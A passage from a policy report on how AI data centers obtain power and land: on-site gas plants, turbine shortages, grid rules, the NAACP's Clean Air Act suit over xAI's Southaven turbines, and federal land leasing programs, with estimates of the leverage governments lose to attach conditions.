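Upfront money is a more serious obstacle. The power plant for a gigawatt of computing with no grid connection costs about $5 billion. Lenders want a customer's contract before they commit, customers want a credible schedule before they sign, and a developer cannot offer one until it has paid deposits on the equipment. The largest companies can avoid this problem by using their own money, as xAI probably did. The developers with the best access to on-site power are therefore often the ones a government would most want in a coalition.

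Most sites plan to join the grid later and keep the on-site machines as backup, which saves the developer the cost of the diesel generators a data center would normally have. Meta's 366-megawatt plant in El Paso, Texas, is to run without a grid connection for its first five years. A long delay in connecting changes the economics, because engines and small turbines need major rebuilds after about ten years of constant use. In Rabobank's model, the average cost of their power falls to about $80 a megawatt-hour by year nine and then returns to about $100. The cost for a combined-cycle plant falls to about $55 by year 15. That is well below the grid price, but it is also close to the bottom of the investment bank Lazard's range of $51 to $129, as reported by Utility Dive.

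An analyst quoted by Gas Outlook (2026) predicted "a pretty rude awakening" for developers that build their own tiny grids with few redundancies. So far only a few large sites have run this way, and none for very long, so there is little operating experience to test this prediction.

### Announced capacity and operating plants

Announcements have grown much faster than construction. In the first edition of Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas counted 46 US data centers planning 56 gigawatts of their own power. A few months later he counted 59, planning about 90 gigawatts. Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports a worldwide count by the research firm BloombergNEF. Martos (2026) gives the largest total in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, written for the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor.

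| Count | What it covers | Planned | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, mid-2026 | 59 US data centers | About 90 GW in all | 1.1 GW | 2 GW |
| BloombergNEF, March 2026 | 115 projects worldwide, gas only | 114 GW | 7.5 GW | 2 GW |
| Martos, August 2026 | US gas plants built mainly for data centers | 189 GW | 16.9 GW | Not counted |

The construction figures differ partly because they are based on different definitions of a project. Thomas counts 1.1 gigawatts of power plants under construction, or about 7.8 gigawatts when he includes sites where only the data center is being built. Martos also includes dedicated plants that are not behind the meter.

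As of mid-2026, Thomas's figure of 2 gigawatts of operating on-site capacity comes from four sites. xAI's two data centers near Memphis have 1,498 megawatts, three quarters of the total. OpenAI's Abilene campus has 360 megawatts, and a Vantage site in Sterling, Virginia, has 132.

Projects can stall long before they need a turbine. Fermi America describes its Project Matador in Texas as under construction, but satellite images showed no noticeable work for months, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Fermi could not raise the money because it had not signed a tenant. More than half of the data center projects Martos tracks have not named a maker for their turbines or engines.

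Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) cites Thomas's estimate that about 30 percent of proposed US gas plants have historically reached operation. He expects 20 to 25 percent of the current pipeline to do so, because so many plants depend on data center projects that are uncertain. At 20 to 30 percent, 38 to 57 of Martos's 189 gigawatts would eventually operate, but the estimate doesn't specify when. DiChristopher and Staines (2026) report that S&P analysts expect on-site plants to serve 22 to 32 gigawatts of North American data center demand by 2030, or about a quarter of the new capacity. The two estimates are compatible because many plants could open after 2030 and part of each plant's capacity is spare.

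Holbrook and colleagues are more optimistic. They count 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders for on-site AI power, about 20 of them from the second quarter of 2026. Binding orders are better evidence than press releases, but some buyers have no site for their equipment, and turbines from failed projects are already being resold. Thomas expects between 5 and 13 gigawatts to be running by the end of 2027. Even 5 gigawatts would be enough for several frontier-scale campuses.

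### Turbine backlogs and the switch to engines

Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, dominate the market for large gas turbines. In December 2025 they were taking orders for 2028 and 2029. By September 2026, their earliest open slots were after 2030.

Gas turbine makers have been slow to expand. Turbine blades have to survive extreme heat and speed, and four firms make most of the Western supply of them. Turbine makers are also wary because demand has collapsed twice since the late 1990s. GE Vernova plans to reach 24 gigawatts a year, only about its level from 2007 to 2016.

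Developers have responded by buying other machines. Engine capacity in US data center projects more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 45 gigawatts, by Martos's count. The number of manufacturers with large orders for on-site data center power rose from 12 to 22 in about a year. INNIO, which makes the engines for a large OpenAI site in Texas, plans to raise its annual output from 3.5 gigawatts in 2025 to about 10 by 2030. The investment bank Jefferies expects annual global supply of turbines and close substitutes to grow by more than 80 percent by 2030, according to Latitude Media.

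A developer that insists on a turbine can buy another customer's place in the queue. In the clearest public case, the buyer paid 16 percent more than the original price, or 46 percent more with all costs included. At that rate, a developer buying $1 billion of equipment would pay up to $460 million extra to get it several years sooner.

The shortage may be moving to other parts of the power plant. Engines can't supply power to a data center without transformers and switchgear, which data centers and utilities also need. Engine power plants also compete for electricians with the data centers beside them. Air permits can add a year or more, even in Texas.

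### How grid policy encourages self-supply

Governments are now asking developers to bring their own power, mainly to protect other customers from higher bills and blackouts. In the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary commitment from March 2026, large technology companies promised to build, bring or buy the power their new data centers need and to pay for it themselves. The pledge encourages on-site generation but doesn't require it, because a company can also comply by financing new plants on the public grid.

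A 2025 Texas law lets ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, disconnect users of more than 75 megawatts when supply is short. In August 2026, the state paused grid approvals but exempted sites that supply their own power. While the pause lasts, developers that want to stay on schedule have a strong reason to build their own power plants.

As a middle course, ERCOT also lets a site that builds new generation accept a cap on what it draws from the grid, under rules that took effect in July 2026. A 1,000-megawatt data center, for example, might agree never to draw more than 100 megawatts and get the rest from its own plant. This arrangement lets the site use more power sooner than the transmission lines alone would allow, although ERCOT does not describe it as a faster connection.

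In Ohio, the utility AEP stopped signing new data center agreements from March 2023 to July 2025. Its new terms require data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they request for 12 years, even if they use less. The state created a 45-day approval process for behind-the-meter power plants that requires no public hearing. AEP has since told its regional grid operator that it cannot reliably serve any of 13 gigawatts of new data center demand until late 2031.

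Federal regulators are trying to make the grid easier to use. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM, the grid operator for 13 states, to write clear rules for data centers located beside power plants. At the Energy Department's direction, FERC also opened a rulemaking on faster connections for users above 20 megawatts. On June 12, 2026, it accepted a PJM plan to study urgent new power plants in about ten months. On June 18, it gave all six regional grid operators under its authority 60 days to justify or reform their rules for large users, including those on behind-the-meter power, as Rabobank describes. These measures could eventually shorten the wait, but they will not do much for Texas, where FERC has little authority over the grid and developers plan the most on-site capacity.

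Rabobank estimates that data center growth in Texas, the Northwest and the Rockies would be 40 to 60 percent lower without state policies allowing on-site generation.

### What leverage governments give up

A government that controls a queue can offer a place at the front in return for obligations. Suppose the ordinary wait for the grid is 60 months, a data center takes 18 months to build, and a government offers coalition members a connection within 12 months. A member then opens at month 18. If a holdout must wait for the grid, it opens 42 months later, and at $200 million a month the inducement premium is $8.4 billion.

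If the holdout installs engines that run after 24 months, it opens six months after the member, which costs it $1.2 billion. It also pays an extra $184 million a year for power during the three years before the grid arrives, or about $550 million in total. The premium falls to roughly $1.75 billion, which would still cover the $1 billion of obligations in the earlier example. But if the government needed 24 months to connect its members, they would open no sooner than the holdout. The premium would then be only the $550 million saved on power, which would not cover the obligations.

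Governments may never have had the larger sum to bargain with, because they can reorder the queue for grid connections but can't quickly add the power that applicants are waiting for. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that the US grid's spare capacity is close to zero and will turn negative in 2027. To connect a gigawatt campus within a year, officials would often have to take the power from other applicants or risk blackouts. Governments that encourage self-supply lose the most leverage where the grid still has room and the delay comes from studies and paperwork.

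They would also need a legal basis for the conditions. Regulators already attach terms to grid access. Texas has let two data centers use power from existing plants beside them, subject to conditions. Within 30 minutes of an order from ERCOT, the state's grid operator, the data centers must cut their demand or switch to backup power, and the plants must return their full output to the grid. But these terms protect the power supply, and a utility regulator would probably need new authority to ask how a company guards its model weights.

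On-site gas leaves some government controls in place. FERC approves interstate pipelines and states issue air permits, though both decide on grounds that have little to do with AI. The government could still slow holdouts by requiring manufacturers to fill other customers' equipment orders first, but this works less well as developers switch from turbines to engines. A requirement that covered only the three large turbine makers would barely slow a developer buying from other manufacturers, so it would also have to cover engines, fuel cells and perhaps switchgear.

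If a developer plans to connect a site to the grid later, the government gets another chance to bargain. But by then the developer may have been training models there for several years, and it can keep running its own plant if it dislikes the terms. At some sites, developers will not need to bargain over a connection at all. Meta, for example, designed its Ohio campus never to connect to the regional grid.

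## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

A developer that generates its own power still has to comply with air pollution law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has powered two data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines, and opponents of both projects claim that it ran turbines without the required permits. The dispute over the second project is now in federal court. Musk's rocket company SpaceX has bought xAI, which is now called SpaceXAI.

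### Colossus 1

xAI began leasing the site of its first data center, Colossus 1, in March 2024. Much of the public detail about the turbines there comes from the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which the civil rights organization filed over the later project. The NAACP alleges that 16 turbines with about 105 megawatts of capacity were powering Colossus 1 by August 2024, and that xAI had installed 35 by the end of March 2025, with about 421 megawatts. It also alleges that nobody applied for an air permit before the first 16 started running.

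The Shelby County Health Department approved up to 15 turbines on July 2, 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s xAI Under Fire In Memphis Over Gas Emissions* (2025). The permit limits their emissions of nitrogen oxides, gases that help form smog, to 87 tons a year. xAI removed the other 20 turbines, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The NAACP and a local group appealed the permit. xAI replied that it was following all local and federal rules and called the appeal "politically driven". No court ruling on the earlier turbines is known.

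xAI vice president Brent Mayo said at a public meeting that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at Colossus 1. The NAACP takes this to mean that xAI planned to use unpermitted turbines again, though Mayo may have been talking about xAI's construction methods in general.

### The Southaven plant

Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but its power plant is about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, so Mississippi's regulator handles the plant's air permits. An xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought the Southaven land in July 2025, and on July 25 Mayo told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about the plan to install turbines. Four days later, the department replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines were exempt from permitting. It called them "mobile" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and "temporary" because each was meant to stay for less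 than twelve months.

The first three turbines were on site by August 1.

| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Basis for the count |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2025 | 3 | Emails from xAI's consultant to the state |
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | Aerial photographs |
| January 3, 2026 | 27 | Aerial photographs |
| April 14, 2026 | 33 | Satellite image |
| Mid-May 2026 | 57 | Court filings |
| July 2026 | 59 | Press report |
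| July 30, 2026 | 69 | Company statement |

The first four counts come from the NAACP's court papers, and the others from IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*, Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* and Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026). The 27 turbines installed by the end of 2025 had a combined capacity of 495 megawatts.

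Meanwhile, MZX Tech applied on August 22, 2025 for a permit to build a permanent plant on the same land with different turbines. The state issued the permit on March 11, 2026. It covers 41 turbines with 1,200 megawatts of capacity, but none of the trailer-mounted ones. Approval took 201 days, even though emails between federal and state officials mention a "rush to get this permit finalized". If xAI had applied for a permit for the temporary turbines in July 2025 and waited as long, it could not have started installing them until early 2026.

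The permanent turbines are late. According to Mississippi Today, the state has let the company run some of the temporary ones for another five months. On July 30, 2026, the company announced an agreement with the state to remove all 69 on a fixed schedule. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* gives the deadline as July 2027, almost two years after the first turbines arrived.

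### What a permit would have required

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on how much of certain pollutants the air may contain. Each state writes a plan for meeting these limits, and once the EPA approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it. Mississippi's plan requires a company to get a permit before building any new stationary source of these pollutants, unless a listed exemption applies. The permit limits the source's emissions.

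Larger plants in areas that officially meet the national limits need a further permit, under a program called Prevention of Significant Deterioration. It applies to a plant like Southaven's if the plant could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant in a year. Before building, the company must:

- use computer models to show that the plant's emissions won't push the surrounding air over the national limits;
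- accept emission limits based on the "best available control technology", which the regulator sets case by case after weighing energy, environmental and economic costs;
- go through a public comment process.

The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the best technology for gas turbines is generally selective catalytic reduction, which converts nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. The EPA has reported that these systems are often designed to remove more than 90 percent of the nitrogen oxides.

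The permit for the permanent Southaven plant allows about 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from 1,200 megawatts, or 0.35 tons per megawatt. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 temporary turbines there could emit about 1,700 tons a year from 495 megawatts, or 3.4 tons per megawatt, roughly ten times the permitted rate for the permanent plant.

### The "mobile source" argument

Mississippi's plan exempts mobile sources without defining them. xAI argues that a turbine on a trailer qualifies, as the state's letter accepted.

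The NAACP answers with the EPA's definition, which limits mobile sources to motor vehicles, nonroad vehicles and nonroad engines. The turbines don't propel themselves or carry anything, so they could only be nonroad engines. That category includes small portable generators but excludes any engine covered by the federal emission standards for new stationary equipment. Those standards apply to stationary turbines that burn at least 10 million BTU of fuel an hour. At 33 percent efficiency, a turbine of that size produces about 1 megawatt, while the smallest ones at Southaven produce 13.

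In January 2026, the EPA published revised standards for new turbines. It wrote that it had historically regulated combustion turbines, "even those that may be portable", as stationary sources, not nonroad engines. It described a stationary turbine as one that isn't self-propelled or meant to be moved while it runs, though it may be mounted on a vehicle. The older standards had almost the same definition, so the EPA was largely confirming its existing position. The number of turbines at Southaven then rose from 27 to 69 in about six months.

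The NAACP argues that Mississippi's plan does not exempt temporary turbines. The plan instead lets the state issue a permit covering several locations for mobile equipment. The NAACP also disputes that the turbines are temporary. They stand on concrete pads, connected to gas and water lines and 17 transformers, and even the smallest model is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds.

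### Emissions and health claims

The emissions figures in the case are mostly estimates of what the plant could release in a year, so its actual emissions may be lower. The NAACP's engineer estimated that 33 turbines could emit 2,508 tons of nitrogen oxides and 236 tons of fine particles. The plaintiffs estimate that the plant as later enlarged could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, 400 tons of fine particles and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The next largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the 11-county Memphis area emitted 743 tons in the latest year of federal data that the NAACP cites.

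Only the 14 smallest of those 33 turbines had catalytic systems. xAI's consultant told the state that the larger models in the first group used water injection, which the NAACP does not consider an adequate control.

Research links these pollutants to asthma, heart and lung disease and premature death, and the NAACP says local ozone levels already exceed the federal standard. Some of its members live less than a mile from the plant. It mainly describes them as worried, disturbed by noise at night and spending less time outdoors, and it bases its claims about disease on the general research. No court has found that the plant has made anyone ill.

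The state maintains that the temporary turbines comply with its regulations. The company said in its July statement that it was investing in advanced emission controls for its mobile turbines.

### The lawsuit

The Clean Air Act allows private citizens and organizations to sue over many violations. For most claims, they must first give the company, the state and the EPA 60 days' notice. If the state or the EPA brings its own case and pursues it diligently, the private suit cannot go ahead. A court can order the company to comply and impose penalties, but nearly all of the penalty money goes to the US Treasury, and the plaintiffs don't receive damages.

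The NAACP gave notice on February 13, 2026 and sued on April 14, after neither government had acted. It made three claims:

- xAI and MZX Tech built and ran the plant without the state permits that every new stationary source needs.
- They also lacked the permit and the pollution controls that the law requires of a major source.
- The plant breaks separate federal rules on hazardous pollutants, which apply because it could emit 19 tons of formaldehyde a year, above the 10-ton threshold.

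On May 6, the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop running the turbines while the case continues.

xAI asked the court to dismiss the suit in June. It relied on the mobile-source exemption and argued that the NAACP had no standing, meaning that it had not shown the kind of injury that entitles it to sue. It also argued that citizen suits under the Act are unconstitutional because only the executive branch may enforce federal law.

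### The national security argument

The federal government sided with xAI through an unusual legal maneuver. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, filed on June 15, the Department of Justice (2026) asked to join the NAACP's case as a plaintiff and then to dismiss it. A plaintiff can normally drop its own case without the court's approval if the defendant has not yet filed an answer. The department claimed that this right let it end the NAACP's case as well.

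The Justice Department argued that the Clean Air Act gives the government the leading role in enforcement, and that a private group seeking penalties payable to the Treasury over the government's objection would be taking over a presidential power. E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights* reported that legal experts thought this reversed how the system is meant to work. The Act lets the government block a citizen suit by enforcing the law itself, but here the government claimed the right to block one to leave the law unenforced.

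The department called the continued operation of Grok, xAI's AI model, "a matter of paramount national security". It relied on a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said Grok was one of only three advanced models suitable for critical operations on the military's Secret and Top Secret networks. He also said it had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the campaign against Iran. The department's account of the facts did not include a figure for how much of the Southaven plant's power the military version of Grok needs.

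Governor Tate Reeves of Mississippi also supported dismissal, warning of an immediate disruption to the state's economy. In July, the Justice Department told the court that EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin backed its motion too (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*). The suit relied on the EPA's own position, stated in January, that portable turbines are stationary sources.

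### The October rulings

On October 19, Judge Debra Brown allowed the government to join the case but refused to let it end the suit. She found that the Act could not reasonably be read to give the government that power, and that Congress meant to let people sue even when federal and state authorities decline to. According to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*, she wrote that "the Court does not consider the United States' national security concerns relevant". The department had argued that the court should not review its reasons, so she did not have to decide whether the military needed the turbines.

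On October 30, she rejected xAI's own motion, The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reported. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan and that the NAACP can sue, and she rejected xAI's arguments that the citizen-suit provision is unconstitutional. The state's letter did not bind her. She ruled on the law, and the emissions and health figures remain allegations. She has yet to decide whether xAI is liable.

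The state regulator does not consider itself bound by the ruling either. It pointed out, in a statement quoted in La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*, that it is not a party to the case and that the ruling can still be appealed. It said it would make sure its policies comply with the law once the litigation ends.

On November 30, the federal government asked the trial court to let it appeal the refusal to dismiss the NAACP's suit, according to Setty (2026), in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*. The outcome could affect other data centers. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* notes that a win for the NAACP would confirm that a state's approval does not necessarily protect a company from a private suit.

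The court had set a hearing on the injunction request for August 24, but the request was still pending on October 30. Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, listed no later ruling on its case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, as of November 22.

### What the penalty could cost

The maximum penalty is $124,426 per day of violation, or $45.4 million for a full year. By comparison, opening early and using 495 megawatts for a year would be worth about $1.2 billion, if we apply the earlier illustrative value of $200 million a month to a gigawatt of capacity.

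| How the court counts violations | Maximum penalty for one year | Share of the $1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole plant | $45 million | 4% |
| One for each of the NAACP's three claims | $136 million | 11% |
| One for each of 27 turbines | $1.2 billion | About 100% |

The penalty could therefore be a minor expense or cancel the gain, depending on how the court counts violations. The NAACP asks for the maximum "per day per violation" but describes the plant as a single source, which points toward the lower figures. No ruling has settled the question. The court can also impose less than the maximum, and it might well do so because the state had told the company by letter that it needed no permit.

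An injunction is a bigger threat to xAI than a penalty counted per plant. At the same illustrative value, losing 495 megawatts for two weeks would cost about as much as a year of penalties at the lowest rate in the table. The timing of the injunction decision may therefore matter more than the size of the fine, because an injunction will have little effect if it comes after xAI has replaced the temporary turbines with permitted ones.

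### Who can use the permit as leverage

xAI avoided delays in getting power by installing its own turbines without waiting for a permit. Nothing in the case suggests that it was trying to escape an AI safety condition. No one is known to have offered it power or land in exchange for protecting its models or letting officials test them.

xAI also came to depend on Mississippi's regulator. It needed the state to accept the exemption, approve the permanent plant, extend the temporary turbines' stay and agree to a removal schedule. The state could have used any of these decisions to bargain over pollution controls, though probably not over AI models.

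State officials have been willing to enforce other rules against the company. In August 2026, the regulator sent MZX Tech two notices for starting construction at Southaven without water pollution permits. The maximum penalty is $25,000 a day, and the company told investors the penalties could total $6.1 million, which is small compared with its planned $20 billion investment there.

The federal government had the power to enforce the Clean Air Act but chose to defend xAI. Its stated reason also makes it harder to attach safety conditions to inputs such as power and chips. If the Pentagon believes that only three models can do certain work, it has a strong reason to keep all three developers supplied. A threat to cut one of them off over a safety condition would then be hard to believe, even if the government owned the land or controlled the licenses.

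Citizen suits provide a check even when the government is unwilling to act, but Congress created this one for air pollution. A security clause in a federal lease or chip license would not automatically let outsiders sue. Citizens' rights to sue may also weaken. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* notes that the logic of the government's argument for controlling these suits could apply to other environmental laws.

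If the October 30 ruling survives, it will make trailer-mounted turbines a slower alternative for some developers. At $200 million a month, a permit that takes 201 days would add about $1.3 billion to the inducement premium, provided the government's own site already has its permits and the air permit delays the private one. Often the air permit won't cause a delay, because a developer whose data center takes 18 months to build can apply at the start and have the permit long before it needs power. xAI moved faster than that. It acquired the Colossus 2 site in March 2025 and had 18 turbines supplying the data center by November. If it had also had the Southaven land in March and applied then, a 201-day review would have ended in September or October, about two months after it began installing turbines.

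## Private, state-owned and tribal land instead of federal land

Both of xAI's Memphis data centers are on private land, and each was running on turbine power within about eight months of xAI leasing or buying the site. Both sites already had large buildings, so most developers would need longer. But a government that offers federal land in return for obligations is competing with private sites that can be developed on schedules like these.

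### What federal land has to offer

The largest AI campuses need a thousand acres or more in one piece, and federal agencies own many parcels that size. In March 2026, the Army chose to negotiate with the investment firm Carlyle over about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and with the data center company CyrusOne over about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah, according to the Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*.

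Old federal industrial sites may also have useful infrastructure. According to POWER magazine, the Energy Department's 3,556-acre site at Paducah, Kentucky, where a plant enriched uranium until 2013, has heavy transmission lines, a water treatment plant and fiber connections.

Price gives developers little reason to choose federal land. The Army asks for at least the market rent, and land is a small part of the cost of a campus. At a hypothetical $100,000 an acre, the whole Paducah site would cost $356 million, less than half a percent of the $100 billion that companies plan to invest there.

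Security may matter more. CNAS, a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that Energy Department land offers a unique opportunity to protect AI data centers from theft and sabotage. But private developers can also pay for fences, guards and screening, so federal land's security advantage is probably greatest for customers with classified work.

Federal land can also reduce local control. At some of the nine bases that the Army offered in November 2026, only the federal government has legislative authority, which may limit what state and local officials can regulate. National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* suggests that exclusive federal authority has become more valuable as local opposition to data centers has grown.

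### What a federal lease costs the developer

A project on private land usually avoids federal environmental review unless it needs a federal permit or federal money. Leasing federal land requires that review, and the Army will not sign a lease until the review is complete. Consultations on historic sites and endangered species may add to the wait.

Agencies also take time to choose a tenant. The Energy Department asked for offers at Paducah on November 4, 2025 and announced its choice almost nine months later, on July 29, 2026, when it still had to negotiate the final contracts. If land were the only thing holding up a gigawatt campus, a nine-month delay would cost $1.8 billion at the earlier illustrative value of $200 million a month. The delay might cost nothing if the campus had to wait even longer for power.

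Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026) sets out the main terms of the Army's November offer:

- The lease runs for 25 years. A developer can propose renewals but cannot negotiate the substantive terms.
- If the grid fails, the developer must supply the base with power within an hour and keep doing so for at least 14 days.
- Before it disturbs the ground, the developer must post a bond or letter of credit to cover the eventual cost of decommissioning. An independent engineer sets the amount, with no credit for scrap value.
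- The developer must be majority US-owned. It can't use the Army's land as security for a loan, and the Army must approve any change of ownership.
- The project must avoid drawing on aquifers and be at least water-neutral.
- Pentagon cybersecurity rules apply, including those for protecting defense information.

The cybersecurity rules are the closest of these to the security terms of Executive Order 14141, but they cover defense information and control systems, not model weights specifically. The Army also prefers rent in kind, such as infrastructure, electricity or computing power. Analysts cited by CoStar say this makes a project's income harder to predict and value, which could make the project harder to finance.

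Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Perkins Coie, warn in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* that building on federal land may be too slow and difficult to keep up with data center growth. National Law Review reports that the Army and Air Force got mixed results when they sought data center developers in 2025. Developers seemed wary of the lease restrictions, environmental reviews and base security requirements when comparable private sites were available. This is a legal commentator's impression, not a count of refusals, but it is the most direct evidence here that the availability of private land makes federal offers less attractive to developers.

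The Army worries about losing tenants too. Mother Jones' *Trump’s Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026) reports that a House committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would ban Chinese-built components from data centers on military bases. The Army objected that the ban would drive more than $1.3 billion in private capital away from its land. The Army has an interest in making this claim, but if it expects a rule about components to deter investors, it would probably resist a rule about their customers' AI models.

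### The federal program so far

When the Energy Department named its 16 possible sites in April 2025, it hoped data centers there would be running by the end of 2027, according to KUNC's *National laboratory campuses in the Mountain West could host data centers* (2025). Most of the target dates are now later than that.

| Site | Planned size | Latest known status | Expected dates |
|---|---|---|---|
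| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10 GW | SB Energy is developing it, and OpenAI plans to lease most of it | Grid power from 2029 |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | 3 GW | Carlyle chosen in March 2026 to negotiate a lease | First operation in fiscal 2027 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW | Brookfield chosen in July 2026, final contracts not yet signed | Complete in 2031 or 2032 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 GW | Amentum chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease | None given |
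| Dugway, Utah | 1,201 acres | CyrusOne chosen in March 2026 to negotiate a lease | First operation in fiscal 2029 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 245 acres | Proposals were due in December 2025, no winner known | None given |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Depends on the proposal | At least one proposal pending in February 2026 | None given |
| Nine Army bases | Depends on the proposal | Proposals due January 18, 2027 | Full data center power within five years of the lease |

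Portsmouth, another former uranium plant, is by far the largest. Developers plan to build up to 10 gigawatts of new generation there, 9.2 of them from gas, and invest $4.2 billion in the grid, according to AP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026). SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank, leases the land from the Energy Department. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a 20-year lease at the campus, according to Law360's *2 Firms Guide Ohio Uranium Site Data Center Development*. The lease covers most of the site, according to Forster's *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (2026).

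OpenAI is therefore due to train or run models on federal land, but as SB Energy's tenant. As with Brookfield at Paducah, an obligation in the government's lease would apply to the AI company only through its contract with its landlord.

AEP expects to start supplying Portsmouth in 2029, according to ServerNews' *SoftBank построит 10-ГВт ИИ ЦОД и газовую электростанцию*. That is about two years before late 2031, the earliest date AEP has given for other new data centers. The new power plants and transmission lines probably explain the earlier date better than federal ownership of the land does.

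At Paducah, the energy company NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives a completion date of 2031, but the companies expect full capacity in 2032. Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the power contract, so federal ownership does not remove state control. According to NNSA (2026), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, Savannah River would start with gas and move to nuclear power.

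The Army's proposed data center complex at Fort Bliss has the earliest date. EnergyCapital's *Texas data center proposed by U.S. Army could use more power* reports that within a few years the complex would use more electricity than El Paso Electric's 460,000 customers combined. Mother Jones notes that the military has not explained where this power will come from.

The Air Force has offered land at five more bases. The parcels at one of them, Edwards in California, range from about 100 to more than 550 acres, according to the base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers*.

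### Data centers on public land in the West

The Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management controls far more land than the other agencies on this list. By October 2026, it had at least 35 pending or active applications related to data centers, covering more than 24,000 acres in six western states. At least 17 were for campuses, according to an analysis by the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, reported in CNA's *At least 17 data center campuses proposed on US public lands*. The largest campus proposal, near Green River, Utah, covers 10,200 acres.

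Much of this land is remote and has no electricity or water. Law Street Media's *Reporters Probe Trump’s Plan for Data Centers on Public Lands* reports that some developers want it anyway because they hope to avoid local opposition.

The developer of Townsite, an 80-acre data center project near Boulder City, Nevada, first sought a lease on city land. In May 2026, the city's planning commission voted against allowing data centers there, and in June the bureau approved the project on neighboring federal land. The developer already had a permit for a solar farm on that plot, and the bureau decided that the solar farm's environmental review was sufficient for a data center.

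The city had expected about $2.3 million a year from a lease and taxes. The developer's last disclosed payment to the bureau, in 2023 under the solar permit, was $1,207.67, according to The Spokesman-Review's *A legal shortcut greenlit a data center on public land*. In this case federal land was the outside option, and the city lost its leverage.

The Interior Department's own appeals board halted the project and found that the bureau had probably broken environmental law. KTNV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* reports that the bureau then withdrew its approval so that it could reconsider the decision. A developer promised a fast review may lose more time than it gains if the agency cuts the review too short.

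### RAND's comparison of 31 sites

The policy research institute RAND examined the power supply at federal sites in *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* (2026). The researchers graded 12 military sites on energy supply, local power system, supporting inputs, environmental conditions and governance, and compared them with 17 Energy Department sites. They then modeled the cost of powering a 1-gigawatt data center at 31 sites, including some chosen by private industry, under four power-generation scenarios. They also varied the data center's size, cost of capital and cooling needs to see whether the rankings changed.

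Nearly every site had too little existing generation to power a gigawatt data center without major new infrastructure. At that scale, the energy infrastructure would cost about as much as building the data center. No site was best under every assumption, but sites in the Southwest did best in most scenarios, and several in the Northeast were consistently near the bottom.

RAND recommends that agencies screen sites for power before inviting proposals and plan the energy supply alongside the buildings.

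RAND's earlier study, *Assessing the Energy Potential of Artificial Intelligence Data Center Sites* (2026), graded two private campuses alongside the 17 Energy Department sites. It put OpenAI's Abilene campus in the top tier and Colossus in the middle tier. The four sites the Energy Department chose for its 2025 solicitations were all in the middle tier, as was Portsmouth. Two federal sites, the Pantex nuclear weapons plant in Texas and the Kansas City National Security Campus, were in the top tier.

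The two private campuses show that federal land has no built-in advantage in power, but they are too few to show how private land compares in general, especially since leading developers had already picked them. The study also estimates that the grid could deliver at most about 4.2 gigawatts to any single US site by 2030, so a 10-gigawatt campus needs its own generation, more time or both.

### Private land

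A developer often starts by paying a landowner for an option, the right to buy the land later at an agreed price. It can then study the power supply and apply for permits before committing to buy. A large campus typically needs zoning approval from a city or county, building permits, a water supply and an air permit for any generators.

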